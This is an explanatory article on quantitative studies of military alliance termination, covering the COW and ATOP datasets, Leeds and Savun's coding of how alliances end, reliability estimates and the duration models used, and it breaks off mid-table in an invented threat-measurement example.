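# Quantitative studies of what causes military alliances to terminate

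## What counts as the end of an alliance

A military alliance is a written agreement between independent states to cooperate militarily, or at least to consult one another, if conflict threatens. NATO members, for example, must help any member that is attacked. Since the 1960s, political scientists have compiled lists of these agreements going back to the end of the Napoleonic Wars, which they use to estimate how long alliances last and what ends them. The causes they have tested include a declining outside threat, a shift in the members' power, a change of regime in a member state, and the terms of the treaty.

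Before researchers can study why alliances end, they have to decide when and how each one ended. The start is easy to date because leaders sign a document on a known day. Endings are less clear, since some governments publicly denounce a treaty, some let it expire, and others simply stop mentioning it. The coding rules for these cases come first here because they determine what researchers can learn from the later statistics.

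### Two lists of alliances

Political scientists use the word alliance for a formal commitment and call a friendly relationship without one an alignment. Everyday speech is looser. People often call Israel an ally of the United States, for example, although the online textbook chapter *Alliances and War* points out that the two have no formal military treaty in force. The distinction is useful for studying endings because a treaty can expire or a government can renounce it, whereas a friendship weakens gradually.

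The older of the two main lists comes from the Correlates of War project (COW), which collects data on wars and the states that fight them. J. David Singer and Melvin Small first described its alliance data in 1966. The 2013 version, *Formal Alliances (v4.1)*, covers 1816 to 2012 and sorts alliances into three types. Members of a defence pact (Type I) must aid each other if a third party attacks. Type II includes neutrality pacts, whose members promise to stay out of each other's wars, and nonaggression pacts, whose members promise not to attack each other. Members of an entente (Type III) are only obliged to consult each other. COW classifies each alliance by its strongest promise and lists its members, with the dates each joined and left.

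The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions dataset (ATOP), which Brett Ashley Leeds and three colleagues introduced in 2002, goes further into the text of each treaty. QoG, a data catalogue at the University of Gothenburg, lists version 5.1, last updated in August 2022, which covers agreements signed between 1815 and 2018. ATOP's coders record five kinds of obligation separately, so that one treaty can carry several:

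- defence: active military help if someone attacks the ally;
- offence: active military help in other circumstances, without an attack on a member;
- neutrality: no help for the ally's enemy;
- nonaggression: no force against the ally;
- consultation: talks aimed at a common response in a crisis.

They also code a treaty's other provisions, such as its term or any promise of economic cooperation. Their main advance for the study of termination, though, was to code how each alliance ended as well as when. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, used this information to separate broken alliances from those that ended in other ways. Some earlier studies had tended to treat every ending as a breach.

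Leeds and Savun excluded treaties that contain only a nonaggression promise. Such a pact requires no joint planning or policy coordination. The parties keep it by not fighting each other, so explaining how long it lasts means explaining how long two states stay at peace, which other theories address. Leeds and Savun kept treaties that combine nonaggression with a promise of defence, neutrality or consultation.

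They also dropped multilateral alliances, because different members can leave on different dates. This removes NATO and the Warsaw Pact from the sample, so the results may not apply to them. Third, they excluded alliances with any member that COW never recognised as a state in the international system, because data on such members are missing. The sample includes no alliances signed after 1989, because very few of those had ended by 2001, the last year of the data.

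### Dating an ending

ATOP's first rule is to go by what the governments declare. If a leader abrogates the treaty, declines to renew it, or announces that it has lapsed because the other side broke it, the coders record the alliance as ended. If the members affirm that the treaty is still in force, the coders record the alliance as continuing, even if an outsider could point to an apparent breach. For example, Kenya took no active part in the 1977–78 war between Somalia and Ethiopia, despite its mutual defence pact with Ethiopia. Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed the pact after the war, so ATOP treats it as unbroken.

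Sometimes the record is nearly silent after the signing. The coders then fall back on four rules:

1. If the treaty had a fixed term and needed active renewal, it ended when the term ran out. (A treaty that rolls over unless somebody gives notice does not fall under this rule.)
2. If a member clearly violated a major provision, the alliance ended with that violation, unless there is evidence that the members chose to carry on regardless.
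3. If the members broke off diplomatic relations, the alliance ended too.
4. If the members signed a new agreement that contains everything in the old one, or that directly contradicts one of its major provisions, the old alliance ended on the day they signed the new one.

When none of these applies, the alliance is coded as still in force. Two states can also have several alliances with each other at once, because a new treaty that covers only part of what an old one covered does not replace it unless the new treaty's terms provide for that.

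A change of government or political system does not by itself count as the end of an alliance. The coders end an alliance after a revolution only if the new rulers explicitly renounce it. In 1917 the Soviet government declared that it was abrogating all of Russia's alliances, so the coders end them in that year. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the Russian government promised to continue all Soviet international agreements, in line with the Vienna convention on how successor states inherit treaties. The coders therefore did not treat the dissolution itself as ending alliances. If they had assumed that every revolution cancels a country's treaties, any later finding that regime change ends alliances would have been true by definition.

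### Four ways of ending

Leeds and Savun divide endings into fulfilment, loss of independence, violation and renegotiation.

Fulfilment means that the alliance ended at its scheduled date. The category includes alliances that had done their job, but also alliances that one member no longer wanted and let expire. Germany, for example, refused in 1890 to renew its three-year Reinsurance Treaty with Russia. Neither country broke the treaty, but Russia lost a partner it wanted to keep.

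Loss of independence means that a member could no longer conduct its own foreign policy, for reasons unrelated to its ally. Poland's alliance with Britain ended this way when Germany overran Poland in 1939. Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 ended two alliances that are coded differently. Germany broke its own agreement with Austria, so that alliance counts as a violation. Austria's alliance with Hungary and Italy counts as a loss of independence, because neither of those partners had annexed it.

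An alliance ends in violation if a member breaks a major provision or abrogates the treaty before its scheduled end. The Soviet renunciations of 1917 are the clearest example. The code applies to the alliance as a whole and does not identify the member responsible, because each side has reason to blame the other and Leeds and Savun judged responsibility very difficult to establish.

Renegotiation means that the members replaced or amended the treaty in a way that changed their main obligations. Leeds and Savun give the example of two states that replace a promise to defend each other with a promise to consult. The new obligations can also be stronger than the old ones. A change to the alliance's institutions or membership does not count as an ending if the military promises stay the same.

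Violation and renegotiation together make up premature termination, because in both cases leaders chose to change a commitment before it had run its course. Leeds and Savun's sample of bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 breaks down as follows.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Share | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment | 47 | 16% | 7.9 years |
| Loss of independence | 33 | 11% | 11.2 years |
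| Violation | 105 | 34% | 8.8 years |
| Renegotiation | 75 | 25% | 14.3 years |
| Censored (no ending observed) | 44 | 15% | not calculated |
| Total | 304 | | 9.3 years |

Premature terminations thus number 180, or 59% of the sample. Of the 44 censored cases, 27 were alliances still in force at the end of 2001, and new agreements with the same main obligations had replaced the other 17. The total of 304 cases includes 285 distinct alliances and 19 later phases of those alliances. Leeds and Savun counted a phase as a new case when the members had substantially amended the alliance.

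This 2006 preprint gives an overall mean duration of 9.3 years, but the four rows above it average about 10.6 years when weighted by the number of cases. Either the overall mean or at least one of the rows is wrong, so the figures are best treated as approximate. They also leave out alliances that were still running in 2001, some of them decades old by then, so they understate how long a typical alliance lasts.

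Some earlier research had used the duration of alliances as evidence of how well certain kinds of state keep their word. This can mislead, because how long an alliance lasts depends partly on how long its members meant it to last. A pact with a three-year term that is kept to the letter lasts three years, while a pact with a twenty-year term that one side breaks in year fifteen lasts five times as long. In the table, alliances that ended on schedule had the shortest average duration, and those that ended in violation lasted 327 days longer on average. That gap is too small to be strong evidence by itself, particularly with an arithmetical error in the same table, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

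### Keeping a promise when war comes

Termination is also separate from whether allies fight when the treaty requires them to. Britain's alliance with Poland ended even though Britain declared war on Germany over Poland in 1939, while Kenya's alliance with Ethiopia survived Kenya's decision to stay out of Ethiopia's war. Studies of termination cover every alliance for as long as it exists, but studies of wartime reliability cover alliances only when a war triggers their obligations.

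The first statistical studies of alliance reliability, in 1980, measured how often states joined their allies' wars. States did so in about a quarter of cases (27% in Alan Sabrosky's count and 23% in Randolph Siverson and Joel King's). It is hard to see why governments would negotiate treaties that fail three times out of four.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, compared what each ally did with what its treaty required. Many treaties apply only against a named enemy or within a certain region, and many do not oblige anyone to fight, so a state can stay out of an ally's war without violating its treaty. For example, the United States had limited its obligation under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) treaty to cases of communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to help Pakistan, a fellow member, when India fought Pakistan in 1971.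 (A separate bilateral agreement of 1959 arguably did.) By this measure, the share of alliances honoured rose to 74.5%. A later article on the period 1816 to 1944, *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), also found a share of about 75%.

The estimated share of commitments that allies honoured fell again in 2018, when Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same method of comparing conduct with promises but extended the data to 2003. According to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, they found that allies honoured 50% of commitments overall and 41% of defence pacts.

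Most of the difference seems to come from the decades after 1945. Storm counts 59 tests of an alliance in their data between 1816 and 1944, and 43 between 1945 and 2003. A rate of 41.18% across those 102 cases means that allies kept 42 promises. Storm also cites a rate of 13.95% for defence pacts without giving a period, but this equals 6 out of 43, which suggests that it covers the later period. If so, allies kept 36 of 59 promises (61%) before 1945 and only 6 of 43 from 1945 onwards.

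The 61% figure is still lower than the 74.5% figure for roughly the same years. Part of the gap is probably because the higher figure includes nonaggression pacts, and it is usually easier to refrain from attacking an ally than to go to war for one. The threshold for counting a state as a participant in a war may also matter. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann require at least 100 soldiers lost in battle or at least 1,000 troops contributed, whereas Leeds and colleagues, according to Storm, do not clearly state what they required.

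Storm doubts that allies became so much less dependable after 1945. The strongest reason for doubt is that the method can test only a small number of alliances. It requires a war between states with at least 500 battle deaths within a year. Such wars became rarer while defence pacts multiplied, so only 19% of the defence pacts active between 1945 and 2003 were ever tested, compared with 53% in the earlier period. The method leaves out alliances that successfully deter attackers. It also leaves out NATO's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause, because the attacker was not a state.

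Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's coding produces the strange result that the United States honoured none of its alliance commitments after 1945. Storm finds that this result rests on five tests: the two Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, and the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, which counts twice because the United States had promised to defend both. It could not have fought for either one without fighting against the other. Most American bilateral defence pacts also oblige each party only to "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with its own constitution, without specifying how or on what scale. An ally that sends weapons or ships and helps end a crisis has arguably met that obligation, but the coding has no category between fighting and default.

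In November 2025, Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Leeds posted *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, which estimates that members honoured about two-thirds of the alliances whose obligations were triggered by war over two hundred years. This figure falls between the two earlier ones. They too find lower reliability after 1945, especially in multilateral alliances, but they attribute the low multilateral figure to a few closely related cases. They also calculate reliability both by alliance and by individual ally, which can give very different results for multilateral treaties. If one member of a ten-member pact is attacked and the other nine stay out, that is one violation when counting by alliance and nine when counting by ally.

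## How duration models estimate the risk of ending

Once researchers have recorded each alliance's start date, end date and way of ending, they can estimate what made some end sooner than others. They mostly use duration models, a type of regression that medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. A simple average of completed lifetimes would be too low because it leaves out the alliances still in force.

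Suppose ten alliances begin in the same year and a researcher looks at them twenty years later. Five have ended, after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, and the other five are still going. The five that ended lasted six years on average. Counting each survivor as having lasted twenty years raises the average to thirteen, which is still too low because the survivors have not ended.

A researcher using a duration model treats the survivors as censored, meaning that each lasted at least twenty years but its full duration is unknown. Each survivor counts as an alliance that could have ended in any of those twenty years and did not, and after that it drops out of the calculation. The ten alliances in the example were in force for a combined 130 years and five of them ended, which is a rate of 3.8% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the average alliance would last 26 years.

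Researchers describe lifetimes with two functions. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that an alliance lasts longer than t years. It starts at 1 and never rises. Half of the ten alliances lasted more than ten years, so S(10) is 0.5. The hazard, h(t), is the rate at which alliances end at age t among those that have reached that age. If 40 alliances reach their eighth anniversary and two end within the next year, the hazard during that year is about 5%, no matter how many alliances ended earlier.

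The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the sum of the hazard over all the years up to t. The survival function is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where exp(y) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power y. If the hazard is a constant h, this becomes S(t) = exp(−ht).

### From a coefficient to a hazard ratio

The most common duration model in this field is one that the British statistician David Cox published in 1972. It links the hazard to a predictor x:

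h(t|x) = h0(t) exp(bx)

Here x might be 1 if the outside threat has declined since the signing and 0 if it has not. The baseline hazard, h0(t), is the hazard at age t when x is 0, and b is the coefficient the researcher wants to estimate. When x is 1, the hazard is the baseline multiplied by exp(b), which is called the hazard ratio. With several predictors, the exponent becomes b1x1 + b2x2 and so on, so each predictor multiplies the hazard by its own ratio.

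In their model of premature termination, Leeds and Savun estimate a coefficient of 0.485 for a decline in threat. The hazard ratio is exp(0.485), or 1.62, so alliances whose members had seen the threat decline ended prematurely at a rate 62% higher than otherwise similar alliances of the same age. Their coefficient for a change in a member's power is 0.632, which gives a ratio of 1.88. A negative coefficient gives a ratio below 1. In their model of violation, for example, the coefficient for an alliance between a major and a minor power is −0.891, so the ratio is 0.41 and the rate of violation is 59% lower.

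Researchers can estimate b without knowing the baseline hazard. Suppose three alliances have all reached their seventh year, the outside threat has declined for one of them, and one of the three then ends. If the decline made no difference, the chance that the alliance with the reduced threat is the one that ends would be one in three. If the hazard ratio is 1.62, the chance is 1.62 / (1.62 + 1 + 1), or 45%. The baseline hazard at that age is the same for all three, so it cancels out. Software repeats this calculation for every ending in the data and finds the value of b that makes the actual sequence of endings most probable.

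The estimates have wide margins of error. Leeds and Savun's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 2.32 for the threat ratio and from 1.18 to 2.99 for the power ratio. The evidence is therefore compatible with declining threat having a small effect or more than doubling the hazard. The ratio describes an association, which may not be causal.

The size of a hazard ratio also depends on the units of the predictor. Leeds and Savun's democracy predictor is the number of democracies in the pair, from 0 to 2, and its coefficient in the violation model is −0.787. One democracy therefore multiplies the hazard of violation by 0.46, and two multiply it by 0.46 squared, or 0.21. They report a 55% reduction in their table and describe the table's percentages as the change from a predictor's lowest value to its highest, but 55% is the reduction for one democracy, and their model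 implies 79% for two.

### Predictors that change from year to year

Some predictors, such as the wording of a treaty, stay fixed from the signing onwards. Others change while the alliance is in force, and Leeds and Savun's theory is largely about these changes. They therefore built a data file with one row for each year of each alliance, 3,878 alliance-years from 289 alliances. (The other 15 of their 304 cases presumably lacked data on some predictor.)

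An alliance that began in 1900 and ended in 1909 would fill ten rows. If one member's power shifted in 1906, the column for a change in power would contain 0 from 1900 to 1905 and 1 from 1906 on. The column for the ending would be 0 in every row except the last. The alliance provides evidence about the risk of ending from six years without a power shift and four years with one.

The dataset is less informative than its number of rows suggests, because it contains at most 180 premature terminations and rows from the same alliance resemble one another. Leeds and Savun used standard errors that allow for this similarity. Dividing the number of terminations by the number of rows gives a rough estimate of the absolute risk. If nearly all of the 180 terminations are in the dataset, alliances ended prematurely at a rate of 4% to 5% a year.

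Earlier researchers used longer intervals. Bennett (1997), in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984*, divided each alliance into five-year periods, as James Morrow had done in a 1991 study. Both researchers tested whether a change within a period made the alliance more likely to end in that period. Leeds and Savun objected that the total change in conditions since the signing should matter instead, because the members found the alliance worth having when they signed it.

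The two approaches can treat the same history differently. Suppose a state loses a fifth of its power in the second year of an alliance and never recovers, and its ally leaves in the ninth year. With five-year periods, the loss falls in the first period and the ending in the second, when power was stable, so the case counts against the idea that power shifts end alliances. In Leeds and Savun's data, the predictor is still 1 in the ninth year, so the case supports that idea.

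Measuring change since the signing also has a drawback. The longer an alliance lasts, the more likely it is that some member's power has moved past the 10% threshold that Leeds and Savun used. The Cox model compares only alliances of the same age, so age alone cannot create a false association here. But if nearly all old alliances have crossed the threshold, few are left to compare them with, and the estimate depends mainly on younger alliances.

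Bennett's model also differed in how it handled age. He studied 207 alliances from 1816 to 1984 with a Weibull model, which replaces the open baseline hazard with a formula:

h(t|x) = λp t^(p−1) exp(bx)

The number λ sets the general level of the hazard and p sets its shape. The hazard is constant if p is 1, rises with age if p is above 1, and falls with age if p is below 1. With p at 1.5, for example, an alliance in its sixteenth year has twice the hazard of an alliance in its fourth. The Weibull model is useful because p directly estimates how the hazard changes with age, and Bennett's results pointed to a rising hazard. But the model cannot represent a hazard that rises and then falls. If alliances follow that pattern, the poor fit can also distort the coefficients. Leeds and Savun chose the Cox model to avoid assuming a shape.

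A hazard curve can fit the data well and still give a wrong picture of how age affects risk. Zorn (2000), in *Modeling Duration Dependence*, used data on alliances to illustrate the difference between a risk that really changes with age and one that only appears to, because the alliances differ in ways the researcher has not measured. Suppose that half of all alliances are fragile, with a constant hazard of 20% a year, and half are sturdy, with a constant hazard of 2%. The average hazard at the start is 11%. After ten years most of the fragile alliances have ended, and the average hazard among those left is about 4.6%. The hazard seems to fall with age, although it never changed for any single alliance. Bennett (1999), in *Parametric models, duration dependence, and time-varying data revisited*, concluded that findings about the effect of age depend on choosing the right predictors and functional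 form. Leeds and Savun checked for unmeasured differences by adding a random multiplier to each alliance's hazard, and reported no sign of such differences.

Since each row records either an ending or no ending, researchers could also use logit, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. They would then have to specify how the risk varies with age, usually by including a function of age in the model. In *Getting Time Right*, Metzger and Jones (2021) simulated yearly data of this kind and found that Cox models did at least as well as logit models in simple settings and considerably better in more complex ones.

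### What the ratios mean for an alliance's chances

A hazard ratio alone is not enough to calculate how likely an alliance is to last. The calculation also needs a baseline hazard, which a table of Cox coefficients does not include. Suppose that an alliance whose circumstances stay the same has a constant 3% hazard of premature termination each year. This figure is invented, but it is not far below the average of 4% to 5% in Leeds and Savun's data, which includes alliances whose circumstances had changed. The chance of avoiding premature termination for ten years is then exp(−0.03 × 10), or 74%. The other rows of the table multiply the 3% hazard by Leeds and Savun's ratios.

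| Circumstances | Yearly hazard | Ten-year survival | Half have ended after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.0% | 74% | 23 years |
| Threat has declined (× 1.62) | 4.9% | 62% | 14 years |
| Power has changed (× 1.88) | 5.6% | 57% | 12 years |
| Both (× 1.62 × 1.88) | 9.1% | 40% | 8 years |

Across the confidence interval for the threat ratio, estimated ten-year survival after a decline in threat ranges from 50% to 71%.

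The table's figures also apply only if the changes are present from the first day. If both changes instead happen at once after five years, the alliance's annual hazard is 3% for the first five years and 9.1% for the next five, and its chance of surviving ten years is 55%.

The result depends heavily on the invented baseline. With a baseline hazard of 1%, the two changes together would lower ten-year survival from 90% to 74%. With a baseline of 10%, they would lower it from 37% to 5%, although the combined hazard ratio is about 3 in both cases. *Beyond the Hazard Ratio* (Kropko and Harden 2017) describes hazard ratios as vague and hard for many audiences to understand, and proposes ways to convert Cox estimates into expected durations.

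The last row of the table is correct only if the two effects multiply. This assumption is built into Leeds and Savun's model, which has no term for their interaction. But an alliance that has already lost its purpose because the enemy collapsed can hardly lose it again because one member grew stronger, so the true combined ratio might be below 3. The two predictors also overlap, because Leeds and Savun calculated both from CINC scores, which measure each state's share of the world's military, industrial and demographic capabilities. When a member's share rises, the combined share of all other states must fall, and sometimes the states that lose share are the ones that threatened it.

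### Competing ways of ending

The calculation so far counts violation and renegotiation together and ignores the other ways in which alliances end. Statisticians call different kinds of ending competing risks when one prevents the others from happening. *For Causal Analysis of Competing Risks*, by the sociologist Paul Allison of Statistical Horizons, gives the example of a marriage, which can end in divorce or with the death of a spouse but not both. Similarly, an alliance that expires in its tenth year can no longer be broken in its twelfth.

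Researchers usually fit one model for each way an alliance can end. In a model of violation, only violations count as endings. If the members renegotiate an alliance in its eighth year, the researcher treats it as unbroken until then and censored afterwards, like an alliance still in force when the data stop. Leeds and Savun fitted one model for violation, one for renegotiation and a combined one for premature termination, and used the same method in the published version of their study, *Terminating Alliances* (2007).

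Using a separate model for each way an alliance can end can show differences that a combined model would hide. In the 2006 manuscript, a change in a member's power multiplies the hazard of violation by 2.54. The ratio for renegotiation is 1.30, and its margin of error includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The method assumes that, once the predictors are taken into account, the different risks are independent of each other. An alliance that expired must have been just as likely to end in violation, had it continued, as a comparable alliance that did continue. Every duration model makes the same assumption about censoring, but *Non-Independence in Competing Risk Models*, a post on Harvard IQSS's social science blog, notes that the assumption is more obvious when the censored cases are themselves endings.

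The assumption could fail for alliances. A government that no longer values an alliance can break it, but if the treaty has only a year left, it is easier to let it expire. Leeds and Savun's category of fulfilment includes alliances that ended this way.

Suppose 200 alliances have treaties that expire within the year. The outside threat has declined for 100 of them and is unchanged for the other 100. In each group, five alliances end in violation because their members have quarrelled. In the group with a declining threat, ten more have become pointless. The members of those ten would have abrogated their treaties if they had been open-ended, but they let them lapse because the treaties will soon expire anyway.

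A researcher who counts only violations finds five in each group and estimates a hazard ratio of 1, which implies that the decline in threat had no effect. Without the expiry dates, there would have been fifteen violations in one group and five in the other, a ratio of 3. The error arises because the model assumes the ten lapsed alliances were as likely to end in violation as those still observed, when they were the most likely to.

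In *Systematically Dependent Competing Risks and Strategic Retirement*, Fukumoto (2009) found the same pattern in elections. Politicians who expect to lose their seats may retire first, so those who retire are not a random selection of those who might have faced defeat. Fukumoto shows that a common model, the multinomial logit, underestimates how common this strategic retirement is, and he proposes a model that allows the risks of retirement and defeat to depend on each other.

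No test on a given dataset can establish whether two competing risks are independent, because the data show only the event that happened first. Columbia Public Health's *Competing Risk Analysis* gives the example of a patient who dies of a heart attack. Nobody can know whether she would otherwise have died of breast cancer. Likewise, nobody can know whether Germany would have broken its Reinsurance Treaty with Russia if the treaty had not been about to expire in 1890.

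Only 47 of Leeds and Savun's 304 cases ended in fulfilment, which limits how large the problem could be. If all 47 involved a government that wanted out and waited for the treaty to end, the number of alliances that ended because a member wanted out would rise from 180 to 227, or by about a quarter. Leeds and Savun also tested whether their predictors predicted fulfilment. If governments often responded to a declining threat by letting treaties lapse, threat should help to predict fulfilment, but only changes in domestic institutions and provisions for non-military cooperation were statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 47 such endings, the model could easily miss a moderate effect.

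The combined model of premature termination counts violation and renegotiation as the same event, so it does not matter whether those two risks depend on each other. It still requires expiry and loss of independence to be unrelated to the risk of premature termination, after allowing for the predictors.

Statisticians disagree about what to do when independence is doubtful. The Columbia guide holds that separate hazards have no informative interpretation because they depend so heavily on this assumption, and it presents cumulative incidence as the most popular alternative. For alliances, cumulative incidence would be the share of all alliances that have ended in violation by a given age, with those that ended in other ways still in the denominator. Allison recommends separate hazards. He argues that Fine and Gray's 1999 regression method, the one most closely tied to cumulative incidence,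 is not valid for finding causes.

An example with invented numbers illustrates Allison's concern. If the hazard of violation is 3% a year and the hazard of renegotiation is 2%, then 24% of alliances end in violation within ten years. If the hazard of renegotiation rises to 8% and the hazard of violation stays the same, only 18% do. The share falls because members replace more treaties before anyone breaks them, even though they are no less inclined to break them. Cumulative incidence is therefore the right measure for predicting how many alliances will end in violation. Separate hazards are a better starting point for studying what makes governments break treaties, provided that the risk of violation does not depend on hidden waiting.

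### Whether a ratio holds at every age

The Cox model also assumes that a predictor multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age, which is called the proportional-hazards assumption. If declining threat raises the hazard by 62% for two-year-old alliances, it must also raise the hazard by 62% for forty-year-old ones. The baseline hazard can still rise and fall freely as alliances age.

The effect of a treaty provision may well change as the alliance ages. An alliance whose treaty requires the members to merge their military commands might be at high risk of ending in the first few years, while they argue over the details, and at unusually low risk afterwards. A single ratio would average the two periods and might come out close to 1, and a researcher could conclude that joint commands make no difference.

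The usual test, which Patricia Grambsch and Terry Therneau published in 1994, looks for such a drift. For each ending, the researcher compares the alliance that ended with all the alliances of that age that could have ended. In the earlier example of three alliances, the model gave the alliance whose threat had declined a 45% chance of being the one to end. The difference between the actual and expected values is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 if that alliance ends, and 0 − 0.45 = −0.45 if one of the others does. When the true ratio is constant, these differences scatter around zero at every age. If they tend to be positive among young alliances and negative among old ones, the predictor's effect weakens with age.

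Researchers can run the test for each predictor separately or for the whole model at once. The test gives a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a drift at least as strong as the one in the data if the ratios were constant. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as a violation of the assumption. A high p-value does not prove that the ratios are constant, because the test could miss a moderate drift in a sample of a few hundred alliances.

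Leeds and Savun found no sign that the effects of their predictors changed over time in their models of premature termination and violation. In the renegotiation model, three predictors failed the test for constant effects: changes in domestic institutions, peacetime military coordination and democratic membership. The hazard ratio for democracies, for example, may therefore differ between young and old alliances. Leeds and Savun re-estimated that model in a form that allows the three effects to change over time, as Janet Box-Steffensmeier, Dan Reiter and Christopher Zorn had advised in 2003, and the results did not differ.

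The test looks for a trend over time, and a few alliances that lasted many decades can dominate that trend. Researchers can reduce their influence by using a transformed time scale, such as the logarithm of age. But Park and Hendry (2015), in *Reassessing Schoenfeld Residual Tests of Proportional Hazards in Political Science Event History Analyses*, showed with simulations and replications of published work that the choice of scale often changes the conclusion. They advise researchers to check the distribution of durations before choosing a scale.

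The test's result also depends on the software, because some statistical packages have changed how they calculate it. Metzger (2023), in *Implementation Matters*, found that the newer calculation gives far too many false alarms when predictors are correlated. Predictors in alliance data often are, such as the overlapping measures of power and threat. Rerunning an older alliance study today might therefore produce a warning that the original analysis did not, even if the ratios are constant.

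## When the outside threat declines

Most states join an alliance because they feel threatened, so we might expect them to lose interest once the danger has passed. Walt (1997), in *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse*, argued for this view with historical examples. Leeds and Savun adopted his general framework but noted that his evidence was anecdotal, and they set out to test the idea on a large sample.

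### Why a smaller threat weakens an alliance

An ally gives up some freedom to set its own foreign policy, pays for joint planning, and may one day have to choose between fighting someone else's war and deserting a partner. The argument is that governments accept these burdens while they need the help, but find them harder to justify if they come to need it less.

Walt argues that the threat a state poses depends on its relative power, its distance, its capacity to attack and what others believe it intends. The threat can fall because the enemy becomes weaker, which is why wartime alliances usually break up after a victory. It can also fall because other governments decide that the enemy is less aggressive than they had feared, even if its army has not shrunk.

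Sometimes a different country becomes the main threat. Britain, France and Russia drew together between 1902 and 1907, partly because Germany had grown stronger and they had come to see its aims as unusually aggressive. The network of alliances that Bismarck had built for Germany weakened in the same period.

A state may also find another way to protect itself while the threat stays the same. During the Cold War, some experts predicted that nuclear weapons would make alliances between great powers obsolete, because a country that could deter an attack alone would have little need for allies. Walt considers that prediction clearly exaggerated.

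He expects offensive alliances to be more fragile than defensive ones. Once the members have beaten their target, they have no further reason to cooperate and may quarrel over the spoils. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece formed the Balkan League in 1912, defeated Turkey by May 1913, and were soon at war with each other.

### Why some alliances outlast the danger

NATO was the obvious counterexample. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but in 1997 the alliance built to contain it was preparing to admit new members. Walt offered several explanations for why some alliances outlast the threat they were formed against.

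One reason an alliance may survive after the outside threat declines is that a dominant member wants it to continue. That member can pay more than its share, reward loyal partners and punish disloyal ones, as the Soviet Union did when it invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. This works only while the dominant member is much stronger than its allies and still thinks the effort is worthwhile.

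Reputation can also keep an alliance going. A state with many allies may hold on to one it no longer needs, because dropping it would make the rest nervous. Walt thought this explained why the United States kept troops in South Korea in the 1990s, when in his view the need for them had greatly declined.

Groups inside a country may defend an alliance for their own reasons. Some citizens have ethnic ties to the ally, and some military officials need the alliance to justify their budgets. Walt believes such groups can usually delay an adjustment but not prevent it, because few states can keep spending resources on commitments that have lost their value.

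Institutions give an alliance supporters and make it useful. Many officials, officers and analysts have careers that depend on NATO. The alliance also has bases, equipment and procedures that cost less to keep than they did to create. The forces that fought in the 1991 Gulf War and intervened in Bosnia in 1995 relied on these assets.

The last explanation is shared values, which in rare cases can grow into a common identity. Members who see themselves as parts of one political community treat a threat to one as a threat to all, so their alliance can survive without an enemy. Walt doubted that NATO had become such a community, since European and American politicians still answered to their own national voters.

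He therefore expected NATO to come under growing strain and eventually dissolve. It has now outlived the Soviet Union by almost 35 years, but this is weaker evidence against him because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the members a nearby threat again. The latest doubts about the alliance have come from its leading member. *The Atlantic Alliance* (2025) says that commentators already spoke of a crisis under President Obama, but that fear for the alliance's durability is much greater now, under the second Trump administration. This fits Walt's point that a dominant state holds an alliance together only as long as it wants to.

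Walt's framework includes so many reasons for survival that it can explain almost any single alliance after the event. A researcher can attribute an alliance's end to a declining threat, or its survival despite that decline to an institution or a dominant member. Testing whether a declining threat makes an ending more likely requires comparing many alliances, including ones whose threat did not decline.

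Such a comparison will still miss part of what Walt describes. He warns that an ageing alliance can look healthy while it is losing its purpose, because ministers keep meeting and issuing communiqués. ATOP's coders go by what governments declare, so they would record that alliance as still in force. Walt also counts informal alliances, which can fade without any declaration, but the datasets cover only written agreements. If a lower threat weakens alliances more often than it ends them, the statistics will understate the effect of the lower threat.

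### Measuring a threat

The treaty is the most direct evidence of whom an alliance is aimed at, but only 90 of Leeds and Savun's 304 cases (30%) involve a treaty that names an enemy. For the rest, a researcher has to infer from other data which states the members had reason to fear.

According to Leeds and Savun, Bennett's *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* treated a state as potentially threatening to an alliance member if the two had previously been in a militarised dispute, a confrontation in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

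They object that alliances may prevent the disputes that researchers use to measure threat. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (Leeds 2003) had found that a state is less likely to become the target of a dispute if it has allies committed to defending it. Suppose two countries ally against a neighbour that used to send troops across the border every few years. The neighbour is as hostile as before but now stays at home. After ten quiet years, a researcher who relies on recent disputes would conclude that the threat had gone. Because the alliance is still in force, the case would look like evidence that alliances survive a decline in threat. An enemy that the alliance had deterred from the beginning might never appear in the data as a threat.

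Researchers disagree about whether alliances deter attacks. Campbell (2019) argued that alliance formation and conflict need to be modelled together, because the danger of conflict influences who forms alliances. Using joint models, Campbell found no effect of alliances on aggression in either direction. If that is right, the objection to Bennett's measure is much weaker. A decade without disputes would still be weak evidence of safety, because disputes are uncommon even between hostile states.

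Leeds and Savun built a measure that does not depend on disputes. For each member of an alliance in each year, they took these steps:

1. List the member's neighbours and the major powers, since most conflicts involve one or the other.
2. Remove every state that has an alliance with the member.
3. Remove every state whose foreign policy is similar to the member's. The test is the S score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for more similar states. States at or above 0.775 drop out. This was the median score, from 1816 to 2000, for pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power.
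4. Add up the CINC scores of the states that remain.

The total is the member's level of external threat. Leeds and Savun coded an alliance as having experienced a decline in threat if either member's level had fallen by more than 30% since the year the alliance began.

In an invented example, Norland signs an alliance with Sudland in 1900, mainly because it fears its neighbour Ostria. Norland's surroundings that year are as follows.

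| State | Position | Allied with Norland? | S score | CINC score | Counted as a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostria | Neighbour | No | 0.55 | 0.04 | Yes |
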